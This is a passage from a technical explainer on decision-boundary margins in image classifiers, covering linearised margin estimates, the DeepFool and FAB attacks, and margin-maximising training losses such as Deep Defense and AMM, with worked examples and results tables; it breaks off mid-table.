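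Dropping the d_B term from the penalty shows what the linearised margin achieves by itself. For a ten-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance an attack needed barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.15, but the average distance a verifier could guarantee fell from 0.68 to 0.13. On traffic signs, the distance an attack needed also fell, from 0.67 to 0.48.

### DeepFool: linearise, step, repeat

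When the boundary lies beyond the range where the linearisation holds, a natural remedy is to linearise again closer to it. DeepFool does this as follows:

1. Compute all class scores and their gradients at the current point, which is x at the start.
2. Find the rival class whose linearised boundary is nearest.
3. Move to that boundary using the closed-form perturbation.
4. Stop if the network's decision has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.

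The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2%. With two classes this is Newton's method for finding a zero of the score difference, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out. (Some training methods differentiate through these steps.)

For k = 5, the procedure works well. The first step goes to 0.4, where the cat score is still 0.4 ahead. The next two steps reach 0.533 and 0.552, and the extra 2% moves the image across the boundary at 0.553. For k = 8, the line never crosses a boundary, and steps confined to it would jump from 0.4 to 0.756 and back to 0.271. On a real network, the gradient would usually change direction and take the search off the line.

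When k = −10, the first step again goes to 0.4, but the boundary is at 0.306, so the decision has already changed and DeepFool stops. The algorithm never moves the point back, so even before the extra 2%, it overestimates the margin by 31%, just as the single linearisation does.

A second weakness appears when the gradient changes direction between steps. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the linearised boundary, but the sum of several steps need not be the shortest route from x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, though they found that its perturbations were very small in practice.

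Researchers often use DeepFool to measure margins. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, treated its distances as upper bounds on the true margin and tracked their average during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average rose sharply in the first epoch and then gradually fell, even while the test error was still improving. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, chose DeepFool because, in their experience, slower attacks generally find very similar perturbations.

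### FAB: returning towards the original image

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, reached a less favourable view of DeepFool and designed FAB to correct both weaknesses. Like DeepFool, FAB linearises the network at the current point x_i and selects the nearest boundary hyperplane. It then projects two points onto that hyperplane: x_i and the original image x. Both projections respect the limits on pixel values, which the basic DeepFool step ignores. The next point is a weighted average of the two:

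x_next = (1 − α) · P(x_i) + α · P(x)

P(x) is the point on the hyperplane closest to the original image x, as a minimal perturbation requires. But the hyperplane comes from a linearisation at x_i and is reliable only near x_i. FAB therefore sets α to d_i/(d_i + d_0), where d_i and d_0 are the distances of x_i and x from the hyperplane. As x_i approaches the boundary, α falls and the search stays close to where the linearisation is accurate. FAB also caps α, at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to keep the pull towards x from becoming too strong.

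FAB also lengthens each projection step, by 5% on these datasets. Whenever the new point changes the decision, the attack records it if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards x, and continues. After a fixed number of iterations, it searches the segment between x and the closest recorded point for a closer crossing of the decision boundary.

On the k = −10 line, the first iteration lands at 0.42 and moves back to 0.378. Linearising again at 0.378 puts the boundary at 0.309, and the second iteration ends at 0.3076, within 0.5% of the true crossing.

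Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, four of them adversarially trained, at five perturbation sizes each. Under l_2 attacks, average accuracy was 56.1% with DeepFool and 35.6% with FAB using 100 random restarts. FAB with only ten restarts gave 36.4%, so restarts explain little of the gap. Some of it comes from cases where DeepFool failed outright, including one where it left accuracy 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack did. DeepFool's margin estimates can therefore be close to those of slower attacks on many networks, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report, and still be far too large on others.

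Each iteration of FAB takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. Like DeepFool, the standard version needs a gradient for every class, so its memory use grows with the number of classes. The targeted version fixes one rival class and needs only the gradient of a single score difference. The computation and memory needed per iteration then don't depend on the number of classes, but covering ten rivals takes ten runs. With the ten highest-scoring classes as targets, the targeted version almost always lowered robust accuracy further than the standard version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On MNIST, the standard version was almost always better.

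### Measurements on trained networks

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, compared the single linearisation with a more careful form of DeepFool that takes a quarter of each step, can step back after crossing the boundary, and keeps pixel values within their valid range. It runs for 100 steps and returns the point where the two highest scores are closest to equal. In the k = −10 example, it would converge to 0.306 instead of stopping at 0.4. Mouton applied both methods to ten networks from each of two tasks in a benchmark for predicting generalisation, using 500 training images per network. The two highest scores differed by at most 0.0001 at every point the modified DeepFool returned.

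In the first task, which uses VGG-style networks on CIFAR-10, the average linear estimate was too large for all ten networks. In the second, Task 4 of the benchmark, it was nearly exact, slightly too large for some networks and slightly too small for others. Mouton also plotted individual images for one network from each task. The estimate was accurate for images with very small margins and became less accurate as the margin grew, as the second-order formula predicts. The better agreement in Task 4 can't be explained by its different pixel scaling, which makes its margins roughly ten times smaller but shrinks the estimate and the true margin by the same factor.

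Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, found errors in the opposite direction. They trained a 12-layer network with a smooth activation function to tell ships from planes, using 200 wavelet coefficients per CIFAR-10 image as inputs. They then used several optimisation algorithms to search for the closest boundary point. The linear estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for distances below 0.01, and the factor reached 20 or more for larger distances. The softmax outputs do not explain the underestimate, because linearising probabilities makes the estimate larger.

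Most of that error was in the length of the perturbation. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along the linear direction for the actual boundary crossing, its distance averaged 1.06 times that of the closest point they had found. This search takes little compute because it is one-dimensional. It failed for 7% of the images because the line left the valid pixel range before reaching a boundary. The direction was also less accurate for images further from the boundary.

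These comparisons establish overestimates more firmly than underestimates. A boundary point closer than the estimate proves that the estimate is too large, but if the closest known point is further away than the estimate, the search may have missed a closer one. For the traffic-sign network trained with MMR, the exact margin was available for 12,596 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that optimises each perturbation numerically, found distances that were at least 10% too long for 2,330 of them. Even so, missed points are unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

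Recent measurements on ImageNet also suggest that the linear estimate is mostly too low, at least along the direction that the linearisation selects. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) tested the first DeepFool step, including the extra 2%, on two ResNet-50 networks, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and ViT-S/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. If the linearisation were exact, the step would change the decision for every image. It did so for 8.5% to 39.4% of them, depending on the network. The median change in the score difference was 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, a range that includes the 80% found in the k = 5 example.

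The steps were tiny, with a median root-mean-square change per pixel value of 0.06 to 0.13 on the 0–255 brightness scale, but for 77% to 90% of the images they exceeded the range over which the linearisation held to within 10%. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured this range on the network's internal representation of the image, just before the final linear layer. Iterating corrected most of the resulting error. DeepFool typically needed one iteration when the first step stayed within the linear range, and three or four when the step was more than ten times longer than that range. The median final perturbation was within 0.6% of the length of the shortest one in the same direction that changed the decision. An overshoot like the one for k = −10 was therefore small for most images, although a shorter perturbation may exist in another direction.

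The linear estimate may be less accurate for networks trained to have large margins, because their boundaries are further away. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with l_2 budgets from 0.03 to 5. Along random directions, the linear range stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 brightness steps at every budget, close to its length after ordinary training, even though the networks had become much less sensitive to small perturbations. The range may differ along directions that lead to the boundary, and the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues found should make the estimate more accurate. Neither group measured the error of the linearised margin on adversarially trained networks.

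## How is the linear estimate turned into a training loss?

The linearised margin can differ from the true margin by a large factor, but it is quick to compute and depends on the network's weights, so an optimiser can adjust the weights to increase it. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues built a loss that penalises every training image whose linearised margin is below a chosen target. The loss works with any architecture and any l_p norm.

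### The terms of the loss

For an image x of class y and a rival class j, the loss starts from the linearised margin with its sign kept:

d_j(x) = ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / ||∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)||_q

This is negative when the rival outscores the true class. A hinge function then compares it with a target distance γ:

penalty_j(x) = max(0, γ − d_j(x))

The cat image from the earlier sections has a score difference of 2 and a gradient with l_2 norm 5, so its linearised margin against the dog class is 0.4. With γ = 1, its penalty is 0.6. Once the margin reaches 1, the penalty is zero and no longer affects the weights.

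If the correct label were dog, the same image would have a signed margin of −0.4 and a penalty of 1.4. The boundary would have to move 0.4 to reach the image and another 1 to put it on the correct side with the target margin. Some other methods penalise only correctly classified images, on the grounds that a misclassified image has no well-defined margin. Guo and Zhang report that the two options perform similarly on datasets where the network fits nearly all its training images.

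Each rival class has its own penalty, and the loss takes either the sum or the maximum of these penalties. The truck boundary is 0.375 from the cat image in l_2, so its penalty is 0.625, which makes the sum 1.225 and the maximum 0.625. The largest penalty always comes from the smallest signed margin, so for a correctly classified image the maximum acts only on the nearest linearised boundary, while the sum acts on every linearised boundary closer than γ.

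Two additions complete the loss. A small positive constant η in the denominator prevents division by zero, which could otherwise occur if the two scores had identical gradients. A cross-entropy term keeps up the pressure to classify correctly. In the form that Brooks and colleagues use, with λ setting the weight of the margin term, the loss for one image is

cross-entropy + λ · max over j ≠ y of max( 0, γ − (f_y − f_j) / (η + ||∇f_y − ∇f_j||_q) )

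with a sum over j in place of the outer maximum if preferred. Training minimises the average over a batch of images. This differs from the support vector machine, which maximises the single smallest margin in the training set.

To avoid computing a thousand gradients per image on ImageNet, Elsayed and colleagues used only one rival class. One of the paper's reviewers doubted whether this was reasonable. For the cat image, the highest-scoring rival is the dog class, whose boundary is 0.4 away. If only that rival is used, the penalty with γ = 0.39 is zero, even though the truck boundary is only 0.375 away. Brooks and colleagues made the same simplification on CIFAR-10, using the highest-scoring rival to save computation.

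### Why the weight update ignores part of the formula

Let g be the score difference, s the dual norm of its gradient, and θ the weights of the network. The linearised margin is g/s, and by the quotient rule its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇_θ(g/s) = ∇_θ g / s − (g/s²) ∇_θ s

The first term accounts for changes in the score difference and comes from ordinary backpropagation. The second accounts for changes in how steeply the score difference varies around the image. Because s is built from derivatives with respect to the pixels, computing ∇_θ s requires second-order gradients, which differentiate those derivatives with respect to the weights.

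A reviewer asked whether such derivatives exist. In a ReLU network they do, except at the points where a unit switches. For example, take a network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = v · max(0, ux). While the unit is active, the slope with respect to x is uv, and the derivative of this slope with respect to the weight u is v. The second derivative with respect to x alone is zero inside a polytope, where no unit switches, but the weight update does not need it.

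Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020) note in *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* that explicit second-order gradients take a lot of computation as networks get wider and deeper, especially if the loss applies to every layer. To avoid this computation, Elsayed and colleagues treat s as a constant (a "frozen denominator") when they update the weights, which removes the second term. Each evaluation of the loss still uses the current value of s, but the update doesn't account for its own effect on s.

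### What freezing does

Doubling all the scores doubles both g and s. For the cat image, 2/5 becomes 4/10, so the linearised margin stays at 0.4. The frozen calculation keeps the old denominator and predicts 4/5 = 0.8. The table compares this with two other changes to the network.

| Change to the network | g | s | New linearised margin | Frozen prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
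| Double all scores | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Add 1 to the cat score everywhere | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flatten the scores around the image | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The frozen prediction is correct when s does not change. But it predicts a larger margin when the optimiser inflates the scores, even though this leaves the boundary where it was, and it omits the increase in the linearised margin that comes from flattening the scores around the image.

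Rewriting the penalty shows why. With s held constant,

max(0, γ − g/s) = (1/s) · max(0, γs − g)

so each update follows a hinge loss on the logit margin g, with a target γs that differs from image to image. For the cat image and γ = 1, the target is a score difference of 5. Doubling the scores brings the difference up to 4, but at the next update the target is 10.

With the frozen derivative, training can keep increasing the logits without enlarging the linearised margin. Suppose training can change only one parameter, c, which multiplies all the logits and starts at 1. The linearised margin is 0.4 for every c, so its true derivative with respect to c is zero. The frozen derivative is 0.4/c, which is always positive, and gradient descent with small steps makes c grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Cross-entropy also favours a larger c for a correctly classified image,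 but its effect fades much sooner. At c = 5, with only the cat and dog classes, its gradient with respect to c has magnitude of about 0.00009, compared with 0.08 for the frozen margin term with λ = 1. For a misclassified image, both terms favour a smaller c, so the inflation depends on the network classifying most of its training images correctly.

A support vector machine guards against this. Weinstein and colleagues describe the version for data that no plane separates perfectly, in which the loss is a hinge on the score plus a penalty on ||w||². Scaling up w reduces the hinge term for points on the correct side but increases the penalty. Weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout a deep network, can similarly limit the growth of the scores, but it does not restore the missing term. Guo and Zhang note that it does not help to enlarge the margins of nonlinear networks.

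The frozen update can still be useful, because real updates change many weights at once, and some of these updates raise g by more than they raise s. But a fall in the predicted penalty is not evidence that the boundary has moved.

### Earlier losses that kept the gradient term

Two methods from 2017 included the effect of the weights on the gradient. Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, extended the support vector machine's objective to deep networks and showed that this is equivalent to minimising the loss under worst-case perturbations, a robust optimisation problem. Adversarial training computes a perturbation and then holds it fixed while updating the weights. According to the notes to their code, *Margin Maximization for Robust Classification*, their method instead accounts for how the perturbation depends on the weights.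 In the l_2 formula the perturbation is −g·a/||a||², where g is the score difference and a is its gradient, so their method must differentiate a as well as g. They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The robustness test in their code uses DeepFool, which can overestimate the margin.

Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, started from a lower bound. For a differentiable classifier and a single rival class, the decision cannot change under any perturbation of size up to

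max over R > 0 of min( g / s_max(R), R )

where s_max(R) is the largest value of s anywhere within distance R of the image. With several rivals, the smallest g/s_max(R) counts. This is the linearised margin with the gradient at x replaced by the steepest one nearby, which turns an estimate into a guarantee. Take the earlier example in which the score difference falls from 2 at an increasing rate (k = −10), and let the input be a single number. The slope within distance R is at most 5 + 10R, and the guarantee comes out at 0.262. The true margin is 0.306 and the linear estimate 0.4.

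A large guarantee needs a large g and small gradients around the image. Cross-entropy already raises g, so Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on the gradients, the cross-Lipschitz regulariser:

Ω = (1/(nK²)) Σ over images i, Σ over classes l, m of ||∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)||_2²

Here n is the number of training images and K the number of classes. The penalty uses the gradients at the training images, not the steepest ones nearby, so it relies on the same local information as the linearised margin. It rewards smaller gradients, which a margin loss does not do when its denominator is treated as a constant. Doubling all scores quadruples Ω and halving them cuts it to a quarter, though neither moves the decision boundary. The penalty therefore discourages inflating the scores but encourages shrinking them, which only the cross-entropy term counteracts.

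The first tests of the regulariser used MNIST and kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. The attack linearised the classifier, kept pixel values within their limits, and then searched for a point on the decision boundary. The table gives average l_2 distances.

| Regularisation | Test error | Distance found by attack | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
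| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The attack needed perturbations 63% longer than with standard regularisation, at about the same test error, but the guaranteed distance was shorter. Hein and Andriushchenko describe their bound for kernel classifiers as loose, and the average true margin could lie anywhere between the last two columns, so the figures do not prove which classifier has the larger margins.

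Hein and Andriushchenko then trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, for which Ω can be computed quickly from an explicit formula in the weights. On MNIST, the regulariser generally lengthened both distances compared with weight decay and dropout, with similar or better test error. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed a perturbation of length 2.6 with the regulariser, 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. With the regulariser, the altered digit looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so the network's new answer, 8, was defensible. On CIFAR-10, the results were mixed and the guarantees were not significantly better. They suggest that such a simple network may perform too poorly on these images to benefit from the regulariser.

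### Margins at hidden layers

Elsayed and colleagues also apply their loss inside the network. Let h_l be the list of values that layer l produces for an image. The later layers compute the class scores from h_l, so the same formula applies with the gradient taken with respect to h_l instead of the pixels:

( f_y − f_j ) / ||∇_h f_y − ∇_h f_j||_q

At an internal layer, the linear estimate approximates how far the representation would have to move before the two classes tied. Each chosen layer has its own target γ_l, and the loss sums the penalties across layers. A late layer has fewer nonlinear steps between it and the scores, so the linearisation should hold over a longer relative distance there. At the input to the final layer it is exact, because the scores are linear functions of that representation. Weinstein and colleagues place their margin penalty there for this reason, arguing that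 the linear approximation from the network's input quickly loses accuracy away from the decision boundary.

Because the scale of a hidden layer is not fixed, its margin can grow without the input margin growing. Suppose the cat image's score difference is w·h = 2, with ||w|| = 5, so the margin in the space of h is 0.4. If the earlier layers double every value of h, the score difference becomes 4 while w stays the same, and the hidden margin becomes 0.8. But the scores now change twice as fast with the pixels, so the margin at the input is unchanged. Even with an exact update, this would count as progress. Weinstein and colleagues prevent this by dividing the distance by the largest norm of h in the current batch, so that scaling up the whole representation does not increase the result.

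Even after the scale is normalised, a hidden margin can differ from the input margin because the earlier layers stretch some directions more than others. If they stretch distances by at most a factor of L, a true hidden margin of m guarantees an input margin of m/L, which is only 0.1 for m = 2 and L = 20. Guo and Zhang make the same objection to methods that enlarge margins only in a representation, and describe one response, forcing the middle layers to be contractions. L is then at most 1, so the input margin is at least as large as the hidden margin.

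### The target distance and the input scale

Elsayed and colleagues used very large values of γ, which mean little without the scale of the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 1 apart in l_infinity and about 55 apart in l_2. On a scale from 0 to 255, the limits are 255 and about 14,100. Many training pipelines also divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which makes every distance four times as large if the standard deviation is 0.25. Distances between hidden-layer activations have no such fixed limit.

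The linearised margin can exceed these limits because it ignores the bounds on pixel values. For example, a score difference of 2 with a gradient norm of 0.0002 gives a linearised margin of 10,000. In practice, a target γ beyond them keeps the hinge active for nearly every image. The penalty is then γ − d, and minimising it amounts to maximising the average linearised margin, with no preference for images close to the boundary.

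When the denominator is frozen, the update favours images that already have larger margins. Suppose two images both have a score difference of 2, but one has a gradient norm of 5 and the other 0.5. Their linearised margins are 0.4 and 4. The update weights each image's score difference by 1/s, so the image with the larger margin has ten times as much influence. With γ = 1, that image would have zero penalty and therefore no influence. Guo and Zhang report that losses which treat all margins equally lead to poor accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because a few extremely robust images dominate. Choosing a γ that images can reach avoids this, as does using a function that penalises small margins more heavily.

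### Early tests against attacks

Elsayed and colleagues compared their loss with ordinary cross-entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also tested small and mislabelled training sets. Networks trained with the margin loss were more robust to FGSM and its iterated form, both common attacks in 2018, than networks trained with cross-entropy. The ImageNet result was notable because many defences at the time had been tried only on small images.

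The comparison is weak evidence about the margin. One reviewer noted that the experiments omitted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is harder to withstand. Since a frozen denominator encourages large logits, some of the measured robustness could have come from gradient masking. AutoAttack is a stricter test because some of its attacks do not depend on the scale of the logits. Brooks and colleagues later used it to evaluate networks trained with this loss applied at the input layer.

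## What changes when training differentiates through repeated linearisation?

The loss of Elsayed and colleagues linearises the network once, at the training image, and treats the gradient norm as a constant when updating the weights. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018), published the same year, drops both simplifications. It runs DeepFool on each training image, linearising the network again after every step, and differentiates the length of the resulting perturbation with respect to the weights.

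With two classes and the l_2 norm, DeepFool's perturbation is a sum of steps, Δ = r_0 + r_1 + …, and each step is

r_i = −g(x_i) · ∇g(x_i) / ||∇g(x_i)||_2²

where x_i is the point reached after i steps and g is the score difference. The scores and gradients all depend on the weights, so the length of Δ does too. Training can therefore differentiate it and use it as a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that steers the weights towards longer perturbations.

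### What the extra steps contribute

A single linearised margin uses only the scores and gradients at the input, so it stays the same if a training update changes the scores only further along the path to the boundary. Later DeepFool steps linearise at points along that path, so the change can affect them.

For the cat image, the score difference after a distance t is 2 − 5t + (k/2)t². If an update raises k from 5 to 5.1, the difference falls slightly more slowly and the boundary moves farther from the image.

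| Estimate of the distance | k = 5 | k = 5.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.4000 | 0.4000 | 0 |
| Two steps | 0.5333 | 0.5378 | 0.0045 |
| Three steps | 0.5524 | 0.5593 | 0.0069 |
| True crossing | 0.5528 | 0.5599 | 0.0071 |

With one step, training has no incentive to make this change. With three, the regulariser registers nearly all of the improvement.

The benefit disappears when the first step overshoots the boundary, because DeepFool then stops. In the earlier example with k = −10, raising k to −9 moves the crossing from 0.306 to 0.312, but the estimate stays at 0.4. For such images, Deep Defense optimises the same quantity that a single linearisation gives, although it still differentiates the gradient norm.

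Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, report that DeepFool needs one to three steps on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three to six on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, six steps were enough for 99.63% of the ImageNet images.

### The "reverse" network

To differentiate Δ, Yan and colleagues write the calculation of the input gradient as a network of its own. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the gradient is

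∇g(x) = W_0 ( on(x) ⊙ w_1 )

Each column of W_0 holds the input weights of one hidden unit, and w_1 holds the units' output weights. The vector on(x) has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

For example, let the cat–dog difference come from three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Input weights | Output weight | State at the cat image |
|---|---|---|---|
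| 1 | (1, −2) | 3 | on |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | on |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 5 | off |

The reverse pass starts with the output weights (3, 2, 5) and sets the third to zero because its unit is off. It then multiplies each remaining weight by its unit's input weights and adds the results: 3·(1, −2) + 2·(0, 1) = (3, −4). This is the gradient used for the cat image throughout. Dividing the gradient by its squared norm and multiplying by −2 gives the first DeepFool step, (−0.24, 0.32).

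The reverse pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation through both passes produces the second-order gradients. If the output weight of unit 1 rises by a small amount h, the gradient changes by h·(1, −2), and the weight update accounts for this change. Each further DeepFool step adds another forward and reverse pass with the same weights, so the whole calculation resembles a recurrent network.

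Other common layers also have reverse counterparts. A convolution becomes a deconvolution, and a pooling layer, which reduces each small window of values to one number, becomes an unpooling layer. The supplement to *Deep Defense* describes a possible error with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. When windows overlap, two may select the same value. The correct gradient adds both contributions, but many software libraries keep only one when unpooling. The error can accumulate across layers until the perturbation differs greatly from DeepFool's, so the group released a patch.

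For the 2019 paper, Yan and colleagues instead used automatic differentiation, which computes second-order gradients without a hand-built reverse network. They also had to change how some networks normalise their activations, because batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of all the images in a batch, which would make one image's perturbation depend on the others. They replaced batch normalisation in some networks with a method that treats each image separately, and froze its statistics in others.

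### Opposite treatment of correct and misclassified images

A longer perturbation is desirable only if the network classifies the image correctly. If it is wrong, the image should move closer to the boundary with its true class, and eventually across it. Deep Defense therefore adds two sums to the cross-entropy:

λ · Σ over correct images of exp( −c ||Δ|| / ||x|| ) + λ · Σ over misclassified images of exp( d ||Δ|| / ||x|| )

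Dividing by ||x|| expresses the perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm. The constants c and d are positive, so minimising the first sum lengthens the perturbations of correctly classified images, and minimising the second shortens those of misclassified ones. One passage in the 2019 paper reverses these directions, but the formulas in both papers agree. For a misclassified image, DeepFool always perturbs the image towards the true class instead of the nearest rival class. Both exponentials equal 1 on the boundary, so the penalty does not jump when an image crosses it.

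The exponential concentrates the regulariser on correct images near the boundary. At c = 25, the value used in most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, an image with a relative distance of 0.05 has about 150 times as much influence as one at 0.25. The hinge loss of the previous section weights all images below its target distance equally and ignores the rest. The exponential fades gradually, so it needs no target distance, but c still has to suit the scale of the distances. Yan and colleagues set it to 500 on ImageNet, where relative distances are far smaller.

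On MNIST, larger values of c gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness, while c = 5 could give very robust networks with low accuracy. With a very small c, the exponential is almost a straight line over the relevant distances, so images that are already robust keep nearly their full influence.

### What Deep Defense achieved

Yan and colleagues trained existing networks further with the regulariser, for five epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they used ten epochs for AlexNet and one for ResNet-18. The distances in the table are average DeepFool perturbations as a percentage of image length. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, and NIN for network-in-network, a convolutional design.

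| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, Deep Defense | Distance, original | Distance, Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 98.31% | 98.65% | 11.1% | 22.5% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.02% | 99.34% | 20.5% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 79.74% | 81.70% | 2.59% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 89.64% | 89.96% | 4.20% | 5.58% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.91% | 57.11% | 0.298% | 0.454% |
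| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.64% | 69.66% | 0.163% | 0.243% |

The distance rose by between a third and a factor of two, and clean accuracy did not fall on any network.

On the four smaller networks, Deep Defense also produced longer distances than adversarial training on a fixed set of DeepFool images, which reached 16.2%, 26.3%, 3.05% and 5.25%. The fixed set is a fairly weak baseline because perturbations computed for the original network may not remain the worst ones as the weights change, whereas Deep Defense recomputes them at every update. Deep Defense also outperformed adversarial training with FGSM in most tests, and combining the two improved both robustness and clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the group could not get adversarial training to balance accuracy and robustness acceptably, and suspected that it needed more epochs and a more careful mixture of clean and perturbed images.

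The published results also include accuracy under FGSM. Every Deep Defense network scores 50.00% at the reference perturbation size because Yan and colleagues defined that size, for each architecture, as the smallest at which FGSM makes the Deep Defense network misclassify half the test images. Only the other networks' scores at that size are informative. For example, the original MNIST MLP scored 3.31% and the adversarially trained one 22.55%. The reference size also differs between architectures, so the repeated 50.00% does not mean that all the Deep Defense networks are equally robust.

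Training lengthens the perturbations DeepFool finds, but their lengths are only upper bounds on the margin, so an update could make DeepFool less effective without moving the nearest part of the boundary. The supplement to *Deep Defense* also gives average distances for the Carlini–Wagner attack and accuracy under PGD, which allow a partial check. Distances are ordinary l_2 lengths, and the PGD perturbations have an l_infinity size of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the value for the original network, then the value after Deep Defense.

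| Network | DeepFool distance | Carlini–Wagner distance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.81, 1.64 | 0.84, 1.58 | 1.19%, 33.18% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.48, 2.05 | 1.40, 1.84 | 26.17%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.18, 0.36 | 0.29, 0.47 | 21.34%, 45.05% |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.50 | 34.41%, 51.07% |

The improvement carries over to attacks not used in training, including PGD, which uses a different norm. But on all four networks, the Carlini–Wagner distance grew by a smaller proportion than the DeepFool distance (62% versus 100% for the small CIFAR-10 network). DeepFool overestimated the average margin of the MNIST LeNet by at least 6% before training and at least 11% after, so some of the measured gain probably comes from a less accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found longer perturbations than DeepFool, so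 it is a weaker check there.

### How a plain average can lower the smallest margin

The second paper extends Deep Defense into a family of regularisers called Adversarial Margin Maximization (AMM). It mainly aims to improve accuracy on new images, and it examines which images in a batch should count and by how much.

The simplest answer is to maximise the average margin, counting misclassified images as negative. Yan and colleagues work out what this does for a linear classifier with n training points in each of two classes. The margins of the positive class add up to n(w·μ_+ + b)/||w||_2, where μ_+ is the mean of that class. Those of the negative class add up to −n(w·μ_− + b)/||w||_2. In the total, b cancels:

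sum of signed margins = n · w·(μ_+ − μ_−) / ||w||_2

The sum is largest when w points from one class mean to the other, so the best boundary by this criterion is perpendicular to the line between the means. A point far from the boundary affects its direction as much as one right beside it.

Their test data show how badly this can go wrong. One class lies in a very narrow vertical strip at x_1 = −1, with x_2 from −4 to 2, and the other lies in a matching strip at x_1 = 1, with x_2 from −2 to 4. The vertical line x_1 = 0 separates them perfectly, with a margin of about 1 for every point. But the class means are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the average favours a diagonal boundary, which is the line x_1 + x_2 = 0 if it passes midway between the means.

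| Boundary | Average signed margin | Smallest signed margin | Points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1 | about 1 | none |
| Diagonal | 1.41 | about −0.71 | about one sixth |

The diagonal raises the average margin because it is much farther from the points at the far ends of the strips. The margin of (1, 4) rises from 1 to 3.54, which more than offsets (1, −2) ending up on the wrong side. When Yan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 200 points per class with this regulariser alone, the boundary did come out roughly diagonal.

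### Which images count, and how much

AMM has two ways of reducing the influence of robust images. The first is to give small margins more weight. The penalty on a correct image with estimated margin m can be linear, −cm, inverse, 1/(1 + cm), or exponential, exp(−cm). Suppose c = 2 and the two images from the previous section have margins of 0.4 and 4. With the linear penalty, the same small increase in either margin reduces the loss equally. With the inverse penalty, the increase reduces the loss 25 times as much for the image at 0.4 as for the image at 4, and with the exponential penalty about 1,340 times as much.

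This matters because an update can enlarge some margins while shrinking others. Suppose one enlarges the margin of 4 by 0.1 and shrinks the margin of 0.4 by 0.01. The linear penalty falls, so training with it favours the update, but both the inverse and the exponential penalties rise. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) later stated the general requirement that the cost of a margin should be a decreasing, convex function, so that an update which reduces the total cost is unlikely to shrink the smallest margins. They also chose an exponential, but consider the best choice of function an open problem.

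The other way is to leave most correctly classified images out of the regulariser. Maximising only the smallest margin in the training set would match the support vector machine, but most images would then contribute nothing to an update. Guo and Zhang note that using only the smallest margin in each batch also slows convergence, because each update enlarges at most one margin. As a compromise, AMM includes every misclassified image, but includes a correctly classified one only if its margin is the smallest of its class in the batch and among the smallest 20% of the whole batch. In a batch of 100 MNIST digits, at most ten correctly classified images can qualify, one per class.

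On the two strips, the inverse and exponential penalties improved the boundary even when averaged over all points. Applying any of the penalties to only the points with the smallest margins gave a boundary at or near the optimum, with a margin of about 1. For a linear classifier, the choice of points therefore matters more than how steeply the penalty falls.

The balance was different when Yan and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST. They tuned the constants separately for each combination. The test errors are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points.

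| Penalty | All images averaged | Smallest margins only |
|---|---|---|
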